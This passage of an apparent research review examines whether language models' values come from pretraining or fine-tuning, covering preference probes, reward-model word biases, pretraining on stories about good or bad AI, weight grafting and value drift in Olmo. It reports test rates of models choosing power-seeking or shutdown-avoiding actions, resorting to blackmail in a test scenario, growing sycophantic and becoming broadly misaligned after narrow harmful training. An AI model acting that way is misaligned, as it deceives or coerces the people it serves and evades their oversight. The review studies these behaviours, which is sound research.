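The same problem affects the comparison between controversial and uncontroversial topics. Llama 3's chat version was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, as on controversial ones. But "yes" expresses support in 94% of the uncontroversial questions about the United States and in only 65% of the controversial ones, so a model that agreed with everything would show a similar pattern.

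Automatic agreement can't be the whole explanation. On sex education, "yes" appears to express support in two questions and opposition in the other two, yet this was one of the four topics on which models and people were most consistent. The base models may also have been biased towards "yes", since the only worked example they saw had that answer. Balancing the questions and adding a second worked example with the answer "no" would address both problems.

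### Larger and smaller base models

Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences become more coherent with scale, but they measured this trend in chat models. Researchers would have to find it within a family of base models to connect it with pretraining.

Moore and colleagues also queried the smaller versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, but they did not investigate whether their findings hold across model sizes, because smaller models often failed to format their answers properly and tended to favour an option for its position (Llama 3 8B was an exception to this position bias). The ladder test of Ajayi and colleagues can't show a trend across model sizes either, because it included only one base model, GLM-4.5 Base.

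Larger models can seem to have more coherent preferences just because the order of the options affects them less. This would be a bigger problem in a study of base models than in one of chat models, because fine-tuning at least teaches small models how to answer.

The Pythia models would suit such a study because they come in many sizes, and their training data are public and contain little or no chatbot text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* used versions with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and its method needs no lettered answers. One could give each model the same unfinished sentences about pairs of simple outcomes, with each pair in both orders, and count how often the choices form cycles. One would also have to measure how reliably each model repeats its choices.

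Even a clear trend might mean only that larger base models are better at predicting what most writers would choose, so researchers would have to repeat the test with different implied authors. If one ranking remained detectable regardless of the implied author, and was stronger in larger models, that would be the first good evidence of what the override view predicts.

### Predicting an assistant's choices from a base model

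Results from questions and continuations both depend on the prompt, so it makes sense to look for preferences in a base model's activations as well. A 2026 research post, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, did this with Google's Gemma-3-27B. Its author showed the chat version (the "instruct model") two tasks at a time and told it to choose one and complete it. The 10,000 tasks included real user queries, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The author used these choices to fit a utility for each task, with much the same method as Mazeika and colleagues. The chat model preferred mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests, and repeating the measurement gave almost the same utilities (a correlation of 0.94).

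The author then trained linear probes to predict a task's utility from the activations the model produces when it reads that task alone, with no choice to make. On new tasks, the probe on the chat model reached a correlation of 0.86. It correctly predicted the model's choice between two tasks 77% of the time. The maximum possible was about 87%, because the utilities don't fit the choices perfectly.

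Because the model likes mathematics, a probe could do well just by recognising that a task is a mathematics problem. The post therefore trains probes on 11 of 12 topics and tests them on the twelfth. For comparison, it also uses a probe on the base version of Gemma and another on a small text encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector representing its content. The table gives the correlations. The base model's figure appears to be for held-out topics, though the post doesn't say so explicitly. The last column roughly converts each correlation r into the share of pairs that the probe would put in the same order as the fitted utilities, using ½ + arcsin(r)/π and assuming both sets of scores are normally distributed.

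| Source of the activations | Whose choices the probe predicts | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, chat | Gemma-3-27B, chat | 0.82 | 81% |
| Gemma-3-27B, base | Gemma-3-27B, chat | 0.63 | 72% |
| Small text encoder | Gemma-3-27B, chat | 0.35 | 61% |

The middle column matters most for the question of what base models prefer, because every utility comes from the chat model. The second row therefore shows that the base model's activations contain information that partly predicts what the chat model will choose. It does not show what the base model would choose, or whether it has any ranking of tasks.

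A direct test would measure the base model's own choices and try to predict them. There may be little to predict, because when Marks and colleagues let a coin flip decide between two tasks, their base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

Compared with the chat model's own activations, the base model's activations were worst at predicting the chat model's choices on harmful requests, security and legal questions, sensitive creative writing, mathematics and coding. The author notes that developers concentrate on these areas in fine-tuning. This pattern suggests that fine-tuning shaped these preferences, in line with the imposition view. But a similar pattern would appear if fine-tuning had only taught the model to represent these kinds of task in more detail.

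### Where to read the activations

Part of the gap between 0.82 and 0.63 may come from the two probes reading activations at different tokens. The chat model's probe used the special token that opens the model's turn, which the base model had presumably never seen in training. When a reader of the post asked whether this was fair to the base model, the author replied that the base model's probe used the last ordinary token of the prompt instead, and said they planned to try averaging activations over the whole prompt.

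That removes one source of unfairness, but the comparison still favours the chat model. The last token of a task is often just a full stop or a question mark, and a base model's activations there need only contain whatever helps to predict the next word. A chat model has to determine what the user wants and how to respond at the start of its turn. The author conceded that even if the chat model's probe is better, fine-tuning may simply have taught the model to gather information at these tokens.

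*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), the paper that grew out of the post, compared several positions for reading activations in the chat version of Gemma. Three positions around the boundary between turns gave almost identical results, while averaging over the tokens of the task was visibly worse. The choice of position therefore affects the score, and a fairer comparison would use the task average for both versions of the model.

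The reader proposed a different design, which uses the activations of each of two models to predict both models' choices. If each model's activations predict its own choices better than the other model's activations do, then they contain information about its own preferences beyond a good description of the task. The post covers half of this design for Gemma, because it has activations from both versions but choices from only one.

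### Description or evaluation

The reader who proposed the two-model design also objected that the 22-million-parameter text encoder was too weak a baseline for a 27-billion-parameter model. The author tried a much larger encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which came close to the base model and showed a similar pattern across topics.

This makes the 0.63 much less interesting. If a good encoder of a task's content predicts the chat model's choices almost as well as the base model's activations do, the base model may be contributing only a good description of the task. Either may still contain evaluative information, because the encoder also learned from a great deal of human writing. Gilg and colleagues, who use the same encoder, allow that it may pick up some evaluative structure. They also found that probes on the second layer of the Gemma chat model already reach a correlation of about 0.6 on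 new tasks. Those tasks came from familiar topics, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the 0.63, but it suggests that a correlation of this size doesn't require much processing.

The post offers two explanations for the base model's result. The first, based on the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, is that pretraining may teach a model to represent the values of the character it is currently writing, and the model may reuse this mechanism across characters. The second is that base models learn descriptive features that correlate with the chat model's preferences. An animal could, for example, have a representation of "this leads to food" without that representation being a desire. Fine-tuning might later cause such features to drive choices.

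A third possibility is that the probe picks up a prediction about the text to come. One commenter suggested that it might represent what is likely to feature in the answer rather than how much the model likes a task. The author replied that the probe is applied to each task separately, with no choice shown. This addresses the worry about choices, but a base model reading a harmful request may still represent that a refusal could follow, particularly if its training data included chatbot transcripts. A probe could use that prediction to do well on harmful requests, since the chat model avoids them.

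### What a better test would look like

Gilg and colleagues devised a way to distinguish evaluation from description, though they applied it to chat models. An evaluation of a task should change with the reader's preferences, while a description should not. They gave the Gemma chat model 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones on the same subjects, each followed by a prewritten response that complied. On average, their probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower under the default assistant, but 1.15 points higher after a prompt that described a sadist called Damien Kross. A probe on the Qwen3 encoder, applied to the same conversations, scored the harmful versions 3.23 points lower under the default assistant and 1.01 points lower after the Kross prompt.

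This is decent evidence that the Gemma chat model represents how a task fits the current character's preferences, but the result isn't robust. The reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activations at the end of the response. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger chat model, the difference shrank without changing sign. A prompt that told the model to lie also reversed how the encoder's probe scored true and false statements, so a probe's output can follow a persona prompt even when the probe has no access to a model's preferences.

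They also tested whether the direction affects choices. In the Gemma chat model, they added it to the activations on one task's text and subtracted it from those on the other's. The chance of choosing the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the sign. In the earlier post, a similar method shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where the model wavered. In Qwen, the same kind of steering did almost nothing, although the Qwen probe predicted utilities even better than Gemma's, with a correlation of 0.946. A probe can therefore predict preferences very accurately from a direction that has hardly any effect on choices when used for steering, so a correlation of 0.63 in a base model does not show that the model uses the information to choose.

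Different characters share some of these representations. A probe trained on the default assistant in Gemma predicted the sadist's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, even though the two characters' utilities are negatively correlated (−0.15). This result is fragile, because the earlier post found a correlation of −0.16 between a probe's predictions and the same sadist's utilities. If characters do share a representation of value, that fits the selection view, under which the model would have learned it during pretraining in order to write many kinds of people.

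But this sharing did not appear when the character came from training instead of a prompt. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 1,485 examples to make it sadistic, and the default assistant's probe then failed to predict the sadistic model's preferences (a correlation of −0.10). They take this as a sign that fine-tuning installed a preference structure at least partly distinct from the old one, which would fit the imposition view better. Steering also failed in Qwen, so the method may work less well on that model.

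The same experiments would be more informative on a base model. One could write the opening of a story in which a nurse receives a request, write a second version with a sadist instead of the nurse, and train a probe on what each character goes on to do. If a probe trained on the nurse also predicted the sadist's choices, and scored cruel requests higher when the sadist received them, the base model would have a representation of value that depends on the character. Steering along the probe's direction would then show whether this representation affects what the model writes the character doing next. Such a representation would be part of how the model writes characters, and a separate test would still be needed to find a preference that stays the same in every story.

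## Whether values from pretraining survive fine-tuning

A base model's leanings matter more if they persist in the assistant built from it. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning different base models in the same way and checking whether the resulting assistants still differ, or by varying the fine-tuning of a single base model. Thorough, identical fine-tuning should remove the differences between base models on the imposition view, but not on the override view.

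A difference that persists through fine-tuning isn't always a value. It may be an association between words, such as a tendency to follow "greatest" with "freedom". Or the fine-tuning may have been too short to remove a difference in starting points that more training would erase. A value should also show up in unfamiliar choices, and the model's answer should reverse when a question asks for the worst option instead of the best.

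### Love and freedom

Developers usually build a reward model on an existing language model, often a chat model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining*, tested whether the choice of language model affects the reward model's scores. They studied ten leading open reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma.

Their method, exhaustive token search, takes a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and has the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers without sampling. In earlier work, the method showed that one Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based model trained by the same developer on the same preference data scored "Freedom" highest.

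To see whether this was a general pattern, the researchers used a list of 263 words that psychologists associate with agency (pursuing one's own goals, as in "success" and "skills") or communion (relationships, as in "love" and "friends"). They asked the models for the greatest thing ever in 27 wordings and for the worst in another 27. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did when asked for the greatest thing. The difference was medium-sized, and it reversed when they were asked for the worst.

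Llama-based models show a stronger preference for agency than Gemma-based models, but both families prefer communion to agency. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Llama-based models had an average of 2.3 agency words and 3.7 communion words, while the Gemma-based models had no agency words and 5 communion words.

The reversal is good evidence against the simplest word-association explanation, that Llama assigns agency words a higher probability in every context. For some other values, the ranking did not reverse. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based ones did, both as the greatest thing and as the worst. That looks more like a general tendency to produce those words than a preference for authority.

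### Treating one model as a fine-tuned version of another

These reward models were built from chat models, so the difference could have come from Meta's and Google's own fine-tuning. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities that the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assign to 82 of the words. The same pattern appeared in both versions, including the reversal for "worst". This is the most direct evidence that the difference predates fine-tuning, although it comes from one pair of small base models. Both models date from 2024, so some of the difference might still come from chatbot text in their pretraining data.

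They also compared the models with the reward formula behind DPO, which works for any two models (here without the factor β):

r(y) = log π₂(y) − log π₁(y) + a constant

If π₂ is a chat model and π₁ is its own base model, a high r means fine-tuning made the answer more likely. Christian and colleagues instead used a Llama chat model for π₂ and a Gemma chat model for π₁, so their r is in effect the reward that would train the Gemma model to answer like the Llama model.

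The raw difference, r, gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would write. If Llama gives a junk token a probability of one in a million and Gemma gives it one in a billion, r is 6.9. If Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.5 and Gemma gives it 0.1, r is only 1.6. The researchers multiplied r by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the junk token's score to almost nothing and gives "Freedom" 0.48. To check this measure, they trained a version of Gemma to favour ten words about authority. The measure recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried.

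In a comparison of the 3B Llama and 2B Gemma chat models on the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" had the highest score in the shared vocabulary and "Love" had the lowest, apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

The gap between the two words mostly widened as the models got larger, but this may be because larger models put more probability on fewer one-word answers, not because they have stronger values. The score is weighted by probability, so it grows whenever both models concentrate on fewer answers. If Llama gave "Freedom" 0.3 and Gemma gave it 0.06, the ratio would still be five to one, but the score would fall from 0.48 to 0.29.

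### How much preference data it takes

To control the fine-tuning fully, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the same two chat models, using identical settings and about 77,000 preference pairs. The difference between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was largest at the start and narrowed until about a third of the way through training, before either model had seen all the data once. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for words like "families".

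With 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, more data led to a smaller final gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate it. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also showed a large gap, but their training included a term designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its leanings as well.

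More training therefore erases much of the initial difference between Llama and Gemma. Ordinary preference data may do this slowly because it mostly compares whole answers to practical requests. Few of those comparisons would penalise a model for preferring freedom to love, so a reward model can fit them well and keep its original preference. A few thousand pairs that compared agency with communion directly might close the gap much faster. If they didn't, the case that the preference reflects a deep-seated value would be stronger.

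The experiments also don't show how far the leaning extends beyond short answers, though the team's earlier work found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens. Someone who values freedom will often choose it over comfort or security even when nobody mentions the word, so a test of the value would use longer scenarios without words from the list.

Even a modest leaning in a reward model matters in practice, because developers use reward models to fine-tune other models. A reward model's scores are supposed to represent what people prefer. If they partly reflect the reward model's own pretraining, a chat model fine-tuned with those scores could acquire a value that came from the reward model's pretraining data.

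### Pretraining models on stories about good and bad AI

Llama and Gemma differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show what in pretraining produced the difference. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed almost only in the text about AI in their pretraining data. One model's data contained the usual amount of this text, and the researchers filtered most of it out for another. For two more models, they added synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of each model's data. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

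Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one that would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or protect its own goals. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. The researchers told the base models that they were AIs and had them choose A or B, then averaged the results over several wordings and both orders of the options.

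Every model received the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices on the 2,671 scenarios that had matching synthetic documents. The fine-tuned models were also told that they were AI assistants. "At the end" means that the synthetic documents appeared only in the last 1% or so of pretraining.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After fine-tuning |
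|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 44.7 | 41.0 |
| Mostly removed | 30.9 | 31.4 |
| Bad AI added throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Bad AI added at the end | 73.5 | 47.5 |
| Good AI added throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| Good AI added at the end | 0.9 | 14.4 |

Random choices would give 50%. The base model trained on text about bad AI throughout pretraining scored 50.8%, which is too close to chance to be evidence that it leaned towards misaligned actions. The 73.5% rate is evidence of leaning towards them, and the low rates of the models trained on text about good AI are evidence of leaning away from them.

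Much of the difference between base models survived fine-tuning. The two models with documents added at the end were 73 percentage points apart before fine-tuning and 33 points apart after it. The gap between the model with good-AI documents added throughout and the ordinary one shrank less, from about 36 points to 29. A strict version of the imposition view can't easily explain this, since the models went through the same fine-tuning.

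Memory of particular scenarios doesn't fully explain the result. Tice and colleagues held out 1,503 scenarios based on textbooks and wrote no documents about them. On these, the fine-tuned model that had documents about good AI added throughout training chose the misaligned action 9.6% of the time, compared with 38.8% for the ordinary model. However, the held-out scenarios had the same format as the others and were written by the same model. Associating "AI" with the more cautious-sounding of two options would be enough to produce the low rate.

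Supporters of the imposition view can also object that the fine-tuning didn't thoroughly cover the behavior at issue. Its safety examples came mostly from collections about dangerous requests and toxic language, while the scenarios concern deception and the pursuit of power. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch and suggest it explains why the models with good AI became slightly *more* misaligned after fine-tuning. Their experiment shows that pretraining can determine behavior that fine-tuning barely addresses. A fine-tuning dataset aimed at deception and power-seeking could well have made the models behave similarly.

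The model with text about bad AI added throughout its training was the most misaligned of the four main base models, but after fine-tuning it was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on text about bad behaviour made that behaviour easier for fine-tuning to target, much as the 4chan data made toxicity easier to remove. That may be right, but the model with text about bad AI added at the end didn't benefit in the same way and was still the most misaligned after fine-tuning. The researchers trained only one model under each condition, so part of the reversal may be chance variation between training runs.

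The models seem to have learned mostly about AI systems. The synthetic documents hardly changed the base models' scores on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They did affect answers about manipulativeness and psychopathy, but fine-tuning removed most of that effect. The researchers also pretrained a model on stories about a virtuous entity with an invented name, and telling the model that it was that entity made it somewhat less misaligned than the ordinary model. These results fit the selection view fairly well, since the models seem to have learned from the documents what an "AI assistant" is like, and fine-tuning then trained them to act as one.

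### Moving a change from a base model to a chat model

It is expensive to alter pretraining data and then repeat all of the fine-tuning. Researchers often train a finished chat model on synthetic documents instead, although this can damage its other abilities. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, propose an alternative called grafting. They train the base model on the documents, record how its weights change, and add those changes to the chat model's weights:

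θ_graft = θ_chat + (θ_base, trained on documents − θ_base)

Chat and base versions of a model have the same architecture, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, training on the documents raises it to 0.53, and fine-tuning separately lowers it from 0.50 to 0.48, then the grafted model's weight is 0.48 plus the 0.03 increase from the documents, or 0.51, with no further training needed.

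The researchers used documents describing AI models with particular habits, such as a concern for animal welfare or a tendency to promote themselves. They then measured each model's preferences with the utility method of Mazeika and colleagues and calculated its "μ-decisiveness". This is the average of |2P − 1| over pairs of outcomes, where P is the fitted probability of choosing one outcome over the other. A pair with P = 0.9 contributes 0.8, and a pair with P = 0.5 contributes 0. The table gives the results multiplied by 100.

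| Chat model | Unmodified | Trained directly on documents | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

Training the Qwen and Llama chat models directly on the documents roughly halved the strength of their preferences, even though most of the outcomes were unrelated to the documents. It also made the models less accurate about what is real. After direct training, Qwen gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, compared with 18% after grafting and 3% before either procedure.

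The advantage depended on training before fine-tuning began. Nutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo-3-32B, whose developers released a copy of the model from each stage of training. They trained copies from different stages on the documents and added the resulting changes to the final chat model, which scored 61.3 unmodified. It scored 63.4 with the change learned before any fine-tuning, while changes learned at later stages lowered its score to between 31.9 and 44.2.

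This could be evidence that fine-tuning creates coherent preferences and that later training on the same weights disturbs them. Other results in the paper support this more directly because they keep the base model fixed. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B's base model some extra pretraining on ordinary web text, then fine-tuned it on 200,000 examples, far fewer than a developer would use. The resulting model had a μ-decisiveness of only 18, compared with 65.3 for Alibaba's chat version. OLMo-3-32B's two chat versions, which start from the same pretrained model, scored 61.3 and 33.2.

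Pretraining alone doesn't determine how strongly a chat model prefers one outcome to another. This matters for the claim that preferences become more coherent with scale, since the models used to support that claim also differed in their fine-tuning. But a low score could mean that a model answers forced-choice questions badly rather than that it has weak preferences. Measuring the answer probabilities of Qwen's base model before and after each amount of fine-tuning would help separate these explanations.

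To test whether something learned in pretraining survives fine-tuning, the researchers also trained Qwen's base model on the documents about animal welfare and then fine-tuned it. Grafting doesn't test this, because the grafted change never goes through fine-tuning. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how clearly a model showed the intended behaviour, the fine-tuned model scored 46, compared with 29 for a model not trained on the documents and 72 for a grafted model. Some of the behaviour survived 200,000 fine-tuning examples, though it was weaker than in the grafted model.

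A larger experiment was less encouraging. Another group had trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on documents about how an AI should behave. They reported that before fine-tuning, the model never resorted to blackmail in a test scenario that gave it the opportunity, while a comparison model did so 19% of the time. Nutter and colleagues tested the later stages. After supervised fine-tuning, the rates were 31.5% for the model trained on the documents and 37% for the comparison model. After reinforcement learning, they were 32.5% and 45%.

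Fine-tuning seems to have made both models more likely to blackmail. With 400 samples per model, the difference between them after supervised fine-tuning could be due to chance, but the difference after reinforcement learning is probably real. The documents therefore probably had some lasting effect, but the near-perfect behaviour did not survive fine-tuning. Adding the change from the documents after fine-tuning, rather than before, resulted in a blackmail rate of 1.2% or lower.

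Grafting also worked for emergent misalignment, where narrowly harmful training has broad effects. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B's base model on conversations containing bad medical advice and added the resulting change to the chat model. At normal strength, almost none of the chat model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. At triple strength, 15.8% were misaligned, close to the 15.0% they got by training the chat model directly. They conclude that the base model already has what it needs to generalise from bad advice to bad behaviour. On the selection view, this is because the base model can already write a malicious character. But the change had to be tripled to have this effect, which suggests that the base model and the chat model don't represent such characters in quite the same way.

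### Following one model through fine-tuning

When the same base model is fine-tuned in different ways, any differences in the results must come from the fine-tuning. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* followed Olmo-3-7B from its base version to its final chat version, using 43,960 queries that each set two values against each other. A language model judged how far each response favoured either value, and the judgments gave a ranking of 265 values at every stage.

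The ranking changed a great deal. The base model's responses were the least safe, as expected of a model that tends to continue a harmful request instead of declining it. Values such as sensitivity to trauma rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell again during DPO, while values such as luxury and goal orientation fell and then rose. Reinforcement learning changed little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

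Other traits follow the same general pattern of changing mainly in the early stages:

- In *Value Drifts* (2025), a base model took a neutral position on an immigration question and its final chat version took a supportive one.
- *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning.
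- How Olmo 3 models handle risky gambles showed no systematic change during DPO or reinforcement learning. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) suggests that supervised fine-tuning is the main source of the differences between versions.

One argument for the override view is that if a chat model has a trait nobody wanted, the trait must come from pretraining. The growth in sycophancy weakens this argument. In one comparison, half of the preference pairs simply ranked a large model's response above a small model's, and training on those pairs alone made Olmo more sycophantic than training on pairs that GPT had judged. Fine-tuning can therefore produce an unwanted trait even when the data don't appear to be about that trait.

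A better understanding of fine-tuning would let researchers predict such changes from the data. In an earlier paper from the same project, Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, tried this for DPO without training a model. The later post describes the method in more detail. For each value, the researchers find a direction in the model's activations from example responses that favour it. They then take each preference pair, subtract the activations on the rejected response from those on the preferred one, and calculate how far the difference points along the value's direction. The average over the dataset is the prediction for that value:

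predicted change ∝ average of [x(preferred) − x(rejected)] · v

where x is the model's activation and v is the value's direction. Ranking all the values by this number gave a correlation of 0.741 with the ranking of their actual changes.

According to MATS, the programme that supported the research, Olmo mainly became less likely to refuse requests, and the method was probably picking this up. Some values are best expressed by refusing. Respect for intellectual property, for instance, may mean refusing to reproduce a book. When a model refuses less, it expresses all of these values less, so a method that correctly predicts the drop in refusals appears to predict dozens of changes.

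The later post introduces new queries that don't call for refusals, and the changes still tended to follow a general contrast between safer and less safe values. Its predictions were usually better than chance across several models and datasets, but it describes the overall results as somewhat inconclusive. In one failure, Olmo became less safe after training on pairs in which the preferred response was safer than the rejected one. Even the preferred responses were much less safe than what Olmo would have written by itself.

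The effect of a dataset depends on the model trained on it. Training on coding examples with bugs reduced some of Olmo's safety-related values. A separate text encoder, which represents the examples only as harmless programming requests, couldn't predict this, but Olmo's own activations predicted it moderately well. If what a model already represents affects what it learns from fine-tuning data, its values may not be clearly attributable to either pretraining or fine-tuning alone.

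Preferences from pretraining are also hard to find after fine-tuning on deliberately balanced data. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences of training stages, all of which use balanced data until the last stage. Before that last stage, most of the models agreed with each of two groups about equally often. A strong preference that survived from pretraining should have pulled them towards one group. The balanced data may have removed any such preference, or the base models may never have had one.

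### Whether models return to their pretrained behaviour

If fine-tuning only covers up what a model learned in pretraining, a little further training might bring it back. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens because pretraining uses far more data than fine-tuning. They call the tendency "elasticity".

The argument treats a language model as a way to compress text. An efficient code uses fewer bits for likelier text, with a token of probability p taking −log₂ p bits. This bit count is the pretraining penalty in different units, so training a model to predict text well is equivalent to training it to compress text well.

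Now suppose that one model has to compress a large dataset D₁ (pretraining) and a much smaller one D₂ (alignment), and that someone adds a small third dataset. The model has limited capacity, so fitting the new data makes the fit to the old data worse. Ji and colleagues derive that

rate of change for D₂ ≈ k × rate of change for D₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data are 100,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 100,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

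The theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge needs checking. A bigger problem is that it describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, whereas real models learn them in order. The data a network learns last can influence its behaviour far more than its share of the total would suggest, which is why a few thousand conversations can turn a base model into an assistant. The theorem is also not specific to values, and would apply equally to a model fine-tuned to write in French.

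In their first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama base models and saved three successive versions. They then trained earlier versions on responses written by later ones, and later versions on responses written by earlier ones. Training a later version to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, and the researchers conclude that it is easier to return a model to an earlier state than to move it to a later one.

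Some of the differences in loss were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. None of the comparisons tested a return to the base model, since the earliest version had already had a third of the fine-tuning. The two directions also used different models and texts. A later version has been trained more on this kind of data, and an earlier version's responses may be more predictable. Either would lower the loss even if the model had no tendency to revert to its pretrained behaviour.

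In the second, more relevant experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (cheerful film reviews or safe answers), then on 100 to 2,000 negative examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training started out better but declined faster once negative training began, and the decline later levelled off. In Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Among copies of TinyLlama pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, those with more pretraining showed the same pattern.

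Ji and colleagues interpret the fast decline as a return to pretrained behaviour. However, they trained the models to produce negative reviews and unsafe answers, which are not a base model's ordinary output. Larger models also tend to learn more from a small number of examples, whatever the examples contain, so they would decline faster even without any tendency to return to pretrained behaviour.

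The models with the most positive training also ended up worse after negative training than those with less. This doesn't fit the spring analogy, because springs with the same resting length should return to it however far they were stretched. The extra positive training may have taught those models the format of the task, which made it easier for them to learn the opposite content. Fine-tuning on unrelated text that favors neither direction would be a fairer test of whether models drift back by themselves.

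A model can move more easily away from its pretrained behaviour than back towards it. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* took the version of Olmo-3-7B that had finished supervised fine-tuning and trained it with DPO on 16,000 of the original preference pairs, which made it less safe and so moved it back towards the base model. Repeating the training with the preferred and rejected responses swapped pushed it further from the base model, and changed its values more than the original pairs did.
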